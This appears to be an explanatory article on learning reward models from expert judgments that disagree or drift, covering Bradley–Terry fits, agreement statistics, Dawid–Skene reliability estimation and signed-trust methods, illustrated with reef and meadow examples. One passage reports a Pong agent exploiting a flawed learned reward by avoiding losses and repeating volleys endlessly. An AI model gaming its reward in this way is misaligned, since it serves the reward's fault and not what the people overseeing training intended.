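# Learning rewards from domain experts who disagree and drift in their judgments

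## Learning a reward from expert judgments, and measuring how consistent they are

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare examples of the system's output and mark the better ones. A reward model, a function fitted to those judgments, gives every possible output a score, and training then adjusts the system until its outputs score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method, usually abbreviated RLHF, as the central part of the standard training method for language models around the time ChatGPT appeared.

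For many uses, the natural judges are experts, such as physicians for medical advice or ecologists for the condition of a wetland. But experts disagree with each other, contradict themselves when they judge the same item again, and can change their standards over the years. Every learning method handles these inconsistencies in some way, even if only by ignoring where each label came from, and the learned reward can end up matching the judgment of few or none of the experts.

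### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. As the answers came in, the software kept refitting the reward model to them and training the robot to earn more predicted reward. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour.

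The method needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_a and r_b are the scores of two items, the probability that a judge prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_a − r_b))).

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as a's score increases relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same.

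The number β sets how closely choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the judge might as well toss a coin, and at a very large β the judge picks the higher-scoring item practically every time. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, call it the inverse temperature, a term from physics. Turned round, the formula gives the score gap that a set of choices implies:

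r_a − r_b = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of comparisons that a wins. Suppose judges prefer a 70% of the time and β = 1. The gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 2 the same choices imply a gap of only 0.42. Choices alone cannot decide between these two readings, because doubling β while halving every gap leaves all the predictions as they were, so the usual training formula simply sets β to 1. (The same letter has an unrelated use in much of this literature, including the RLHF textbook, where it stands for the strength of a penalty in the last stage of training.)

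For text, the reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for each response. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores give to the judge's actual choice. At a gap of 0.85 between two scores, the loss is 0.36 when the judge picked the higher-scoring item and 1.20 when the judge picked the other. If the judges split seven to three, this gap gives the smallest total loss, so the fit settles there. Because the model takes the item itself as input, it also scores items that no person has judged.

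This last property makes the final stage possible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the classic example. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

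A faulty reward does more damage than a faulty statistic in a table, because training pushes the system to exploit the fault. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of what mattered in the video game Pong. The trained system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

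### One score for everyone

About 40 contractors supplied the data for InstructGPT, and those who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Yet the loss formula includes only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, not who chose between them. Fitting one reward to several people's labels as if they came from one person is called pooling, and it is the default. When several people have judged the same output, some developers merge their labels before fitting the reward, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes this step in its description of the procedure.

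*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of a single Bradley–Terry fit. Preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. One number per item captures these preferences, and only the difference between two items' numbers affects the choice. Comparisons are independent of each other and do not depend on the annotator. Real data often violate these assumptions, as the guide notes.

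The assumption about annotators matters most here. Suppose ten experts each compare a and b ten times, and a wins 70 of the 100 comparisons. Every expert may have wavered, choosing a seven times out of ten, or seven experts may have chosen a every time while three always chose b. The pooled fit returns a gap of 0.85 in both cases, although nobody in the divided group has the mild preference for a that this number represents. Aiyer and Shao point out that a single fit treats variation between people as noise around a ranking that everybody shares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person such a reward describes a "mythical user", and define distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the benefit the learned system delivers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many evaluators does not recover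 a neutral human preference, because the resulting score also depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose.

Researchers knew early on that human labels contain mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under this assumption, a 70% preference implies a score gap of about 0.96 between the clips, instead of 0.85. They used the same 10% for everyone. When human labels worked somewhat less well than artificial ones on the video games, they named inconsistency between contractors as one possible cause but did not pursue it further.

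### Questions with a true answer, and questions without one

How much harm pooling does depends partly on what the experts had to judge. "Which species is this?" is a question of identification. It has a true answer, even if the photograph is too blurred to reveal it, so two experts who give different names cannot both be right. "How healthy is this site?" is a question of evaluation. Part of it is factual, such as how much of the ground is bare or how many species live there, but the rest depends on what the expert thinks makes a site healthy. An ecologist who values rare species may score a meadow differently from one who cares most about dense cover, even if they agree on all the facts.

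Coyne makes a related distinction between three roles a label can have. It can extend the designers' own opinions to cases they had no time for. It can be evidence about some fact, in which case the labeller's credentials matter. It can also carry authority because the labeller belongs to a group entitled to a say in how the system behaves, in which case it matters more that the group represents the population. An ecologist's answer about a species is evidence, but their answer about the health of a site is only partly evidence, and a single recorded score does not show how much.

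*Towards Automated Annotation of Benthic Survey Images* (Beijbom, Edmunds and colleagues, 2015) used photographs of the sea floor at four Pacific reefs, 200 from each, with ten points marked on every photograph. Six reef experts each labelled what lay under every point, assigning 48,000 labels in total. They chose from 20 options that included coral genera, sand and several kinds of algae. At each reef, one of the six was the local specialist, who had labelled the same points one to six years earlier.

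Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, instead had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. One scale concerned whether the chatbot was clear about its own limits. On that scale, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another psychiatrist gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s, and the strict rater gave a 2 to nearly all the responses this second rater marked 4. Interviews showed that the two applied different standards. The strict rater gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient rater thought it enough for the chatbot to recommend professional help without posing as therapy. Examining the responses more closely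 would therefore not resolve their disagreement.

The line between the two kinds of task is not perfectly clear. In the reef study, algae up to a centimetre tall counted as turf and taller algae as macroalgae. That limit is a convention, and it is hard to apply in a photograph taken from directly above.

Ecology is useful evidence for reward learning because its experts often re-examine the same material. Photographs and specimens last, monitoring programmes run for decades, and the records often show who gave which label. AI preference data can seldom be used to check whether a person's judgments are consistent. One large public collection that Aiyer and Shao cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which is little evidence of any one user's consistency. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found most of the major RLHF papers reported no agreement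 statistics in their methods.

The analogy is limited, though, because most tasks in ecology are identification, while a reward has to rank outcomes, which is evaluation. Evidence that reef experts mix up two kinds of algae shows how attention, training and memory fail, but not how often experts hold different values. Ecologists also mostly assign names and counts instead of choosing between pairs, so it often takes an extra step to derive a preference label (a recorded judgment that one item is better than another, or a score or category that implies such an order). The behaviour of human judges on repeated material carries over best, so the terms for it need to be chosen carefully.

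### Measuring consistency

Self-consistency is how often one expert gives the same answer when shown the same item again, and between-expert agreement is how often different experts give the same answer on the same item. They need to be measured separately because an expert who cannot reproduce their own answers will disagree with colleagues for that reason alone. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so their self-consistency is unknown, although a rater who gives the same mark to 92% of the responses is unlikely to be guessing.

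Bias is a consistent difference in one direction between an expert's answers and a reference. Averaging over many items tends to cancel random slips but doesn't remove bias. In the reef study, each expert labelled 2,000 points per reef. The visiting experts' estimates of how much of the sea floor was turf algae still missed the reference by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for the local specialists.

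Drift is a lasting change, over weeks to decades, in how an expert or a group judges the same item. Fatigue is a temporary loss of accuracy or care within a working session. Either can make a second answer differ from the first. The reef experts each worked about 15 hours, in sessions of one to three hours, so a local specialist who contradicted a label from five years earlier may have changed standards, may have been tired, or may have found the point hard to label. Distinguishing these explanations takes several repeats, some close together and some far apart.

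The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two sets of labels match. It depends heavily on the material. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an earlier study of reward learning in which people compared summaries of texts. The same group of researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed.

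Percent agreement is too strict for scores and rankings, since it counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete miss. Rank correlation measures only how similarly two experts order the items, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If one ecologist ranks five sites 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

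Rank correlation does not detect bias. An expert who marks every site one point lower than a colleague has a perfect rank correlation with that colleague and a percent agreement of zero. Ignoring this bias is sometimes right for reward learning, because a constant shift cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula. But ignoring it causes errors when a strict expert scores half the sites, a lenient expert scores the other half, and someone ranks all the sites by the pooled scores. The lenient expert's sites then move up the ranking simply because of who scored them.

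Percent agreement has another defect, which is that some of it comes free. If two experts each call 72% of sites healthy and assign the label at random, they will still match on about 60% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When the experts' observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 60%, κ = (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each expert called 90% of the sites healthy, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. The labellers in the summary study agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so their kappa was about 0.46.

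Beijbom and colleagues reported the reef results in kappa, with the local specialist's earlier labels as the reference:

| Telling this group from everything else | Local specialist, repeating own work | Visiting experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coral | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Macroalgae | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Turf algae | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Crustose coralline algae | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The first column of figures shows self-consistency and the second shows agreement between experts. Coral was easy for everyone. On crustose coralline algae, which form a hard crust over rock, the visitors did poorly, but the specialists scored only 0.51 against their own earlier labels, so much of the apparent disagreement between experts is uncertainty within each of them. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with one person's earlier opinion of a photograph, which may have been wrong.

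There is also no fixed threshold for a good kappa. Beijbom and colleagues mention two popular scales, and the visitors' 0.36 counts as fair on one and poor on the other. Coyne adds a more basic caution. High agreement is a sensible target when there is a fact to find or when the labellers are supposed to reproduce the designers' standard, but if the labels are meant to convey the range of views in a population, a low kappa may be the correct result.

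### Three views of conflicting labels

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in standard RLHF: that each person has a preference about the item, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. Researchers who study expert disagreement differ in how far they accept these assumptions.

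If disagreement is error, experts share an underlying score but stray from it by different amounts, and a reliability parameter fitted for each expert can give the steadier ones more weight. Jafari and colleagues argue instead that their psychiatrists disagree because they hold different values. On this view, experts with coherent but incompatible standards should stay separate in the data and in the reward rather than be combined. Ghafouri and colleagues think the labels are badly measured. They doubt that every answer expresses a stable judgment, and would test and repair the questions before deciding how to combine the answers.

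They give different answers to four questions. Do experts who disagree differ about facts or about values? Does agreement among most experts show that they are right, or could they share a mistake? When an expert's answers change over time, is the cause fatigue, drift, or learning (which would make the later answers better)? And when does pooling experts' judgments change what the reward model learns, so that the system pursues something other than what the experts wanted?

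## The view that disagreement is error: estimating each expert's reliability

When experts disagree about what lies at a point on a reef, at least one of them is wrong, and some people are wrong more often than others. A majority vote still gives a specialist who has worked on the reef for twenty years the same say as a visitor, so several visitors who make the same beginner's mistake can outvote the specialist. It seems better to estimate how accurate each expert is and weight their labels accordingly.

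This argument works even if preferences are less objective than species names, provided the experts broadly share a ranking and stray from it through haste, ignorance or misunderstanding. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that between 20% and 40% of the comparisons in modern training sets for language models may be corrupted or inconsistent. It points out that standard training gives a misclick the same weight as a careful judgment. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of merging votes, which counts a three-to-two split the same as a five-to-nothing vote.

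The obvious way to measure an expert's accuracy is to mix in test items with known answers. Many crowdsourcing platforms do this, according to *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). But such items cost money, and for many expert tasks nobody knows the answers.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing the true answers. They studied patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody can check the patient's true response. The method has two sets of unknowns, the true answer for each item and an error table for each expert. Either would be easy to estimate given the other, so the method starts by guessing one, then alternates between estimating the two.

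An error table, or confusion matrix, has a row for each possible true answer, giving the probability of each answer the expert might report. A botanist might call 30% of sedges grasses but only 2% of grasses sedges. The table records these rates separately, so it can represent bias, which a single accuracy figure would hide.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. For each item, take the share of experts who voted for each answer as the probability that this answer is true.
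2. Fill in the error tables by counting. Of the items that are truly P, what share did this expert call P? An item with a 0.67 probability of being P counts as 0.67 of an item. Count in the same way how common each true answer is.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item. For each possible answer, start with how common it is and multiply by the entry in each expert's table for what that expert reported. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
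4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, step 3 is

P(truth is t, given the labels) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, label 1) × C_2(t, label 2) × …,

where π_t is the share of items whose true answer is t and C_k is expert k's table.

Suppose experts A, B and C label ten photographs as species P or species Q. A and B always agree with each other, and C dissents three times:

| Labels from A, B, C | Photographs | Probability of P, from votes | After one round | At the end |
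|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, P | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P, P, Q | 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Q, Q, P | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Q, Q, Q | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The vote shares imply that about 5.7 of the photographs show P, and that A and B are right on 94% of those and C on 76%. With these tables, the probability of P rises to 0.93 for the two photographs that only C labeled Q. C's accuracy on P therefore falls to 68% in the next round, which raises that probability again and lowers C's accuracy further. At the end, A and B have perfect tables purely because they agree with each other, while C is right on 67% of the P photographs and 75% of the Q photographs.

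Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". No round can make the fit worse, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that in 1979 nobody had shown when the procedure would converge or when the labels contain enough information to recover the tables. Later work has answered both questions for some versions of the model.

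Estimating a full table for each expert also takes a lot of data. With K categories, each table has K(K − 1) free entries (*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, 2013). The table for a reef expert choosing among 20 labels would have 380, many for confusions that hardly ever happen. A common simplification gives each expert a single accuracy for all categories. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the one-coin model.

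### From categories to comparisons

Reward learning mostly uses comparisons, and there the simplification fits naturally. Chen, Bennett and colleagues, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), combined it with the Bradley–Terry model. Each expert k has a probability η_k of reporting the shared order and otherwise reports its reverse. If s is the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b, then

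P(expert k prefers a to b) = η_k · s + (1 − η_k) · (1 − s).

At η = 1 this is the ordinary model, and at η = 0.5 the expert's labels carry no information. The assumption in the 2017 robot experiments, that everyone answers at random 10% of the time, is the special case where η = 0.95 for every expert.

Take two items, i and j, and suppose that before anyone answers, either is equally likely to be the better one. Expert A, who is right 80% of the time, says i. Experts B and C, who are right 60% of the time, say j. A's answer multiplies the odds for i by 0.8/0.2 = 4. B's and C's answers each multiply them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds for i are therefore

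4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1.78,

which is a probability of 0.64. The model overrules the majority. It would still side with A against three experts of B's standard, but not against four.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows for the Dawid–Skene model in general. Here an expert's vote has weight ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 1.39 for A, 0.41 for B and C, and zero for someone who guesses.

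An expert who is right less than 50% of the time gets a negative weight. Suppose A is replaced by D, who is right only 20% of the time. When D says i, the odds for i fall to 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so D's answer supports j exactly as strongly as A's answer would support i. If D says i and the other two say j, the probability of i is only 0.10, because the model in effect reverses D's label and counts it as a third vote for j.

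Nobody has to tell the model that A is right 80% of the time, because rates of agreement contain this information. If errors are independent, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability η_j·η_k + (1 − η_j)(1 − η_k). Let c = 2η − 1, so that c is 1 for an expert who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one who is always wrong. Let m be twice the agreement rate minus one. The formula then becomes m_jk = c_j · c_k, and three experts are enough to solve it:

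c_A² = m_AB · m_AC / m_BC.

In the example, A agrees with B on 56% of pairs and with C on 56%, while B and C agree on 52%. The three values of m are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, so c_A² = 0.36, c_A = 0.6 and η_A = 0.8. With only two experts, there is one agreement rate but two unknowns, so the method needs a third expert or outside information.

In much preference data, only one person has judged each pair. The reward model can then stand in for the missing colleagues, because it has learned from everyone's other comparisons. Cao and colleagues build their method on this idea. If the current model gives the reported preference a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

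w = p·η_k / (p·η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).

For an expert with η = 0.9 and a label that the model gives a 2% chance, w is about 0.16. Training then pushes the scores mostly in the opposite direction from the label. The expert's new η is the average w over all their labels, and the cycle repeats. In one case, the instructions asked for a single category number. The preferred answer gave the right number and then rambled through unrelated problems, while the rejected answer gave the number and one line of explanation. The method estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was correct.

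Cao and colleagues prove that these updates find each expert's true reliability, but only if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

An alternative is to give each expert a separate β in the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that errors become rarer as the score gap grows. An expert with β = 0.5 picks the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 4, and almost always when it is very large. An expert with η = 0.8 never exceeds 80%, however obvious the better item is. A separate β therefore suits an expert who knows the subject but has trouble judging small differences, while η suits one who sometimes misreads the form.

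### Trusting, ignoring and reversing experts

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the second version and let β be negative. Their system learns one reward for all experts and a trust value between −1 and 1 for each expert. A positive value means that the expert's preferences follow the learned reward, a value near zero makes the system ignore the expert's labels, and a negative value makes it reverse them.

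Training starts with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero for everything, so the first step is an ordinary pooled fit, and the larger group of experts determines its direction. Once the reward has a rough shape, trust rises for experts who agree with it, shrinks toward zero for those who answer at random and turns negative for those who consistently oppose it. At every step, the software rescales the trust values so that the largest absolute value is 1. It also gives extra weight to experts whose trust values are far from zero, so the random ones lose their influence sooner.

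The researchers first tested this without any robot. They invented 500 sequences with a known true reward and simulated four experts, who each judged 256 pairs. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward pointed the right way, for their method and for a variant that begins with large random scores:

| Simulated experts | Scores start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
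| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable experts and one reversed expert, average trust settled at about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the reversed one. With ten experts in every possible mixture, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones and did no better than chance when there were five of each. When most of the experts were reversed, it learned the opposite reward.

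The researchers then trained simulated robots using four experts, who each judged a separate set of pairs. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole. When one of the four experts gave reversed judgments, the new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a system trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that weights everyone equally, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half the new method's rate. In a running task, the new method scored about 800 and the competing methods at most 570. The gaps were much smaller when the fourth expert answered at random instead.

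In a walking task with five experts, a reversed expert was at first more useful than a random one. With two reliable and three random experts, the score after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one of the random experts with a reversed one raised it to 533, though the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. A Dawid–Skene version with the same reward network learned more slowly than the main method, levelled off at around 850 against 950, and became unstable late in training.

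Every expert in these tests was a program. The unreliable ones labeled either at random or by the reverse of the true reward, which are exactly the two kinds of failure the method represents. When the fourth expert reversed only a quarter or half of its labels, the method's trust in it settled at a mildly positive value or near zero, so the method did not reverse its labels. Reversing labels helps only when an expert consistently opposes the true reward. An honest expert might do so after reading a scale upside down or because they want something else.

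### Results with real annotators

Shejole and colleagues fitted the same kind of signed reliability to real people's answers. In one dataset, 4,091 online workers had made about 250,000 judgments about which of two faces was older, and the researchers knew the true ages. A plain Bradley–Terry fit that ignored who had answered put 79.01% of pairs in the right order. Learning each worker's reliability raised this to 79.21%. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference, so there was less to gain from learning reliability. In a smaller dataset, where 624 workers compared the difficulty of reading passages, learning reliability raised accuracy from 68.04% to 69.59%. Chen and colleagues' older model reached 70.02%.

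The large differences appeared only when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data. These spammers chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. As their share of the workforce rose to 44%, the plain fit deteriorated sharply, while the reliability models deteriorated far less. Ecologists in a monitoring programme are presumably more like the original workers than the spammers, so the gain from weighting them by reliability may be modest.

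Two teams trained language models on MultiPref, a public collection of comparisons from 227 human annotators. Both used DPO, which trains a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues fitted a full Dawid–Skene table to each annotator, with three possible answers (one response, the other, or a tie), and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. On a benchmark of difficult requests, this raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. When they kept the weighting for consensus but removed the reliability estimates, the Llama model scored 42.5%, below ordinary DPO, so the estimates contributed to its gain. Cao and colleagues report larger gains on another benchmark, where their Llama model's win rate rose from 39.3% to 44.4%.

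These improvements do not prove that the methods identified the better annotators. The win rates come from other language models' judgments, and nobody knows the annotators' true reliability. Cao and colleagues also obtained gains of up to seven points on data without annotator identities, by treating all the labels as one person's work. Those gains must have come from discounting implausible labels, since the method could not tell annotators apart. Huang and colleagues' second dataset also lacked identities, so they used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator. They found systematic differences between positions, but the labels in one position may not all come from the same person.

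The two methods score the same 227 people differently. Huang and colleagues' reliability scores average 0.65, while most of Cao and colleagues' are close to 1. The scales differ because a three-answer table also penalises mistaken ties. Cao and colleagues' scores also moved closer to 1 when the researchers started by assuming that annotators were more reliable. A reliability score is therefore meaningful only within the model that produced it.

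Huang and colleagues traced most scores below 0.4 to annotators who had given too few labels. Even with an answer key, an accuracy estimate based on ten answers from someone who is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Shejole and colleagues likewise found in simulations without hostile workers that modelling reliability made results slightly worse when data were sparse.

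To check reliability estimates, researchers need annotators whose quality they know. Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and corrupted copies of a dataset by set amounts. Their estimates closely followed the real error rates. *REALM* (2026) reports tests of a method that learns one expertise value per annotator without known answers. The method ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen tests. But on a task with only two options, it gave even the reliable annotator a value of 0.28, compared with a true value of about 0.9 in the other tasks. Preference comparisons also have two options, so annotators often agree by chance, which makes their skill harder to estimate.

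### What agreement cannot reveal

The equation c_A² = 0.36 also has the solution c_A = −0.6. With that solution, B and C change from 0.2 to −0.2, so all three experts are wrong more often than right, but every agreement rate stays the same. Similarly, multiplying every reward score and every trust value by −1 leaves each product β_k(r_a − r_b) unchanged, and with it the probability of every label. The data therefore fit equally well whether a meadow is better and the experts are good, or it is worse and the experts have it backwards.

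Choosing between the two readings therefore requires an assumption, usually that most experts are right. Hosseini and colleagues build it in by starting the reward at zero, and Cao and colleagues by starting every η at 0.5 or higher. A reliability model can overrule the majority on a particular item, as it did for A against B and C, but it still depends on most experts being reliable overall.

The scale of the scores is also undetermined, as in a single Bradley–Terry fit, so the labels determine only the ratios between experts' β values. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by giving the scores a set spread, and Hosseini and colleagues by setting the strongest trust value to 1. Neither convention establishes whether the best expert is reliable, because a panel of unreliable ecologists judging very different sites can produce the same labels as a panel of reliable ones judging similar sites.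 The scale also matters later, when a developer trains a system on the reward, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that only sign, scale and an added constant remain undetermined if the comparisons overlap enough. A chain of comparisons has to connect all the items, and shared pairs have to connect all the experts whose judgments carry any information. Their robot tests did not meet this condition, because each expert judged a separate set of pairs and only the common reward network linked them. A monitoring programme in which every ecologist scores only the sites in their own district would not meet it either.

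The calculation from agreement rates also requires errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Suppose B and C trained under the same teacher. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree on 80% of pairs instead of 52%, because they make many of the same mistakes. The formula treats this extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it estimates that B and C are 89% accurate and A only 58%. When A says i and the others say j, the model gives i a probability of 2%. The correct figure, allowing for the shared mistakes, is 71%.

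Experts can make the same mistake without having had a common teacher. The basic model ignores how hard each item is, so if a blurred photograph misleads every expert, the model counts their answers as unanimous evidence for the wrong label. Some later versions add a difficulty parameter for each item. Evidence on agreement is needed to tell how often experts share mistakes.

The fourth difficulty is that the model can treat experts as unreliable when they correctly apply a different criterion. Suppose four ecologists rank meadows by how dense the plant cover is, and a fifth ranks them by rare species. If the two criteria conflict on 80% of the pairs, the fifth ecologist will match the shared order only 20% of the time, even if they apply their own criterion perfectly. The model assigns η = 0.2 and reverses the labels, so each time this ecologist prefers a meadow with rare orchids, the reward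 for the other meadow goes up. If the criteria conflict on half the pairs, η is 0.5 and the ecologist's opinion has no effect. The comparisons look the same as those of someone careless or confused, unless the ecologist judges some pairs again and gives the same answers.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's judgments is appropriate only if everyone has the same underlying objective, and could otherwise override valid preferences. Huang and colleagues write that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of diverse judgments and is not meant to impose a single correct answer. But in such a summary, a person's influence depends on how much they agree with everyone else, which is a strange way to give people a say if their values differ.

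### Known answers and other remedies

A few items with known answers can resolve the sign problem. If an expert is right either 80% or 20% of the time, five test items are enough to tell which with 94% probability, and testing several experts makes a mistake even less likely. Measuring an expert's accuracy to within five percentage points takes far more items, about 250 at an accuracy of 80%. But once the sign is known, accuracy can be estimated mostly from the experts' labels, as long as their errors are independent. Known answers also help with shared mistakes, since B and C would score 60% on the test rather than 89%.

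*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this anchoring with two language models that classified how programmers had used AI. Agreement between only two annotators can't reveal how accurate each one is, so the study used 400 human labels to set the starting error tables. It also started with a mild assumption that each model is right more often than wrong, which keeps the estimates in a table from becoming extreme when they are based on few labels.

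Other remedies relax the original model's assumption, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) makes explicit, that each expert has one fixed accuracy. A botanist may be excellent on orchids and poor on mosses, and anyone's accuracy may change over the years. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets each annotator's reliability depend on the context of the comparison and learns it together with the reward. It also calculates confidence bounds for the scores, so that a system choosing among several responses can prefer one whose lower bound is high. This limits the damage from scores that rest on few or doubtful labels, but the bounds can be wrong if the model of the annotators is wrong.

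All of these remedies work best for identification, where the answer can be checked. A botanist can grow a seedling until it flowers, and records can show how old a person was in a photograph. But someone has to decide how healthy a meadow is, and an expert who fails a test based on that decision may only have disagreed with the person who made it.

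## The view that disagreement reflects different values: keeping experts' judgments apart

Suppose two ecologists agree on every fact about a meadow but weigh them differently. One gives a point for every 10% of the ground that plants cover and a quarter point for each rare species. The other gives half a point for every 10% and a full point for each rare species. Both are competent and consistent, and surveying the meadow further would not resolve their disagreement.

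Averaging the two gives a reward of 0.75 for each 10% of cover and 0.625 for each rare species. A system maximising that reward would give up 10% of the cover to gain two rare species, which the first ecologist considers a bad trade. It would not give up the same cover for one rare species, a trade the second ecologist would gladly make. More labels from the same two people would only make this average more precise.

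When annotators really disagree, fitting a reward is no longer just estimation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue. It also settles trade-offs between values, and does so without anyone having openly chosen them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the idea as a formula. If disagreement is error, item j has one true answer, μ_j, and every expert strays from it. If experts hold different standards, expert i has their own true answer,

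μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where δ_ij is a stable difference in how that expert interprets or evaluates the item. The expert's label can still stray from μ_ij through tiredness or distraction. A pooled fit treats δ_ij as more of the same noise, and four kinds of design try to keep it:

| Design | Output | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | The share of experts who choose each answer | Several experts on the same item |
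| Distribution over rewards | A range of possible scores for each item | Comparisons, with or without names |
| Mixture of groups | One reward per group, and the weight of each group | Comparisons, preferably several per expert |
| Reward for each expert | One reward per expert, tied to a common mean | Labels with names |

### Soft labels

If four of six experts prefer meadow a to meadow b, a majority vote records a win for a. A soft label records 0.67. The training loss for a soft label q is

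−[q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to a. The loss is smallest when P equals q, so the model learns to predict how experts would split, including on items that none of them has seen.

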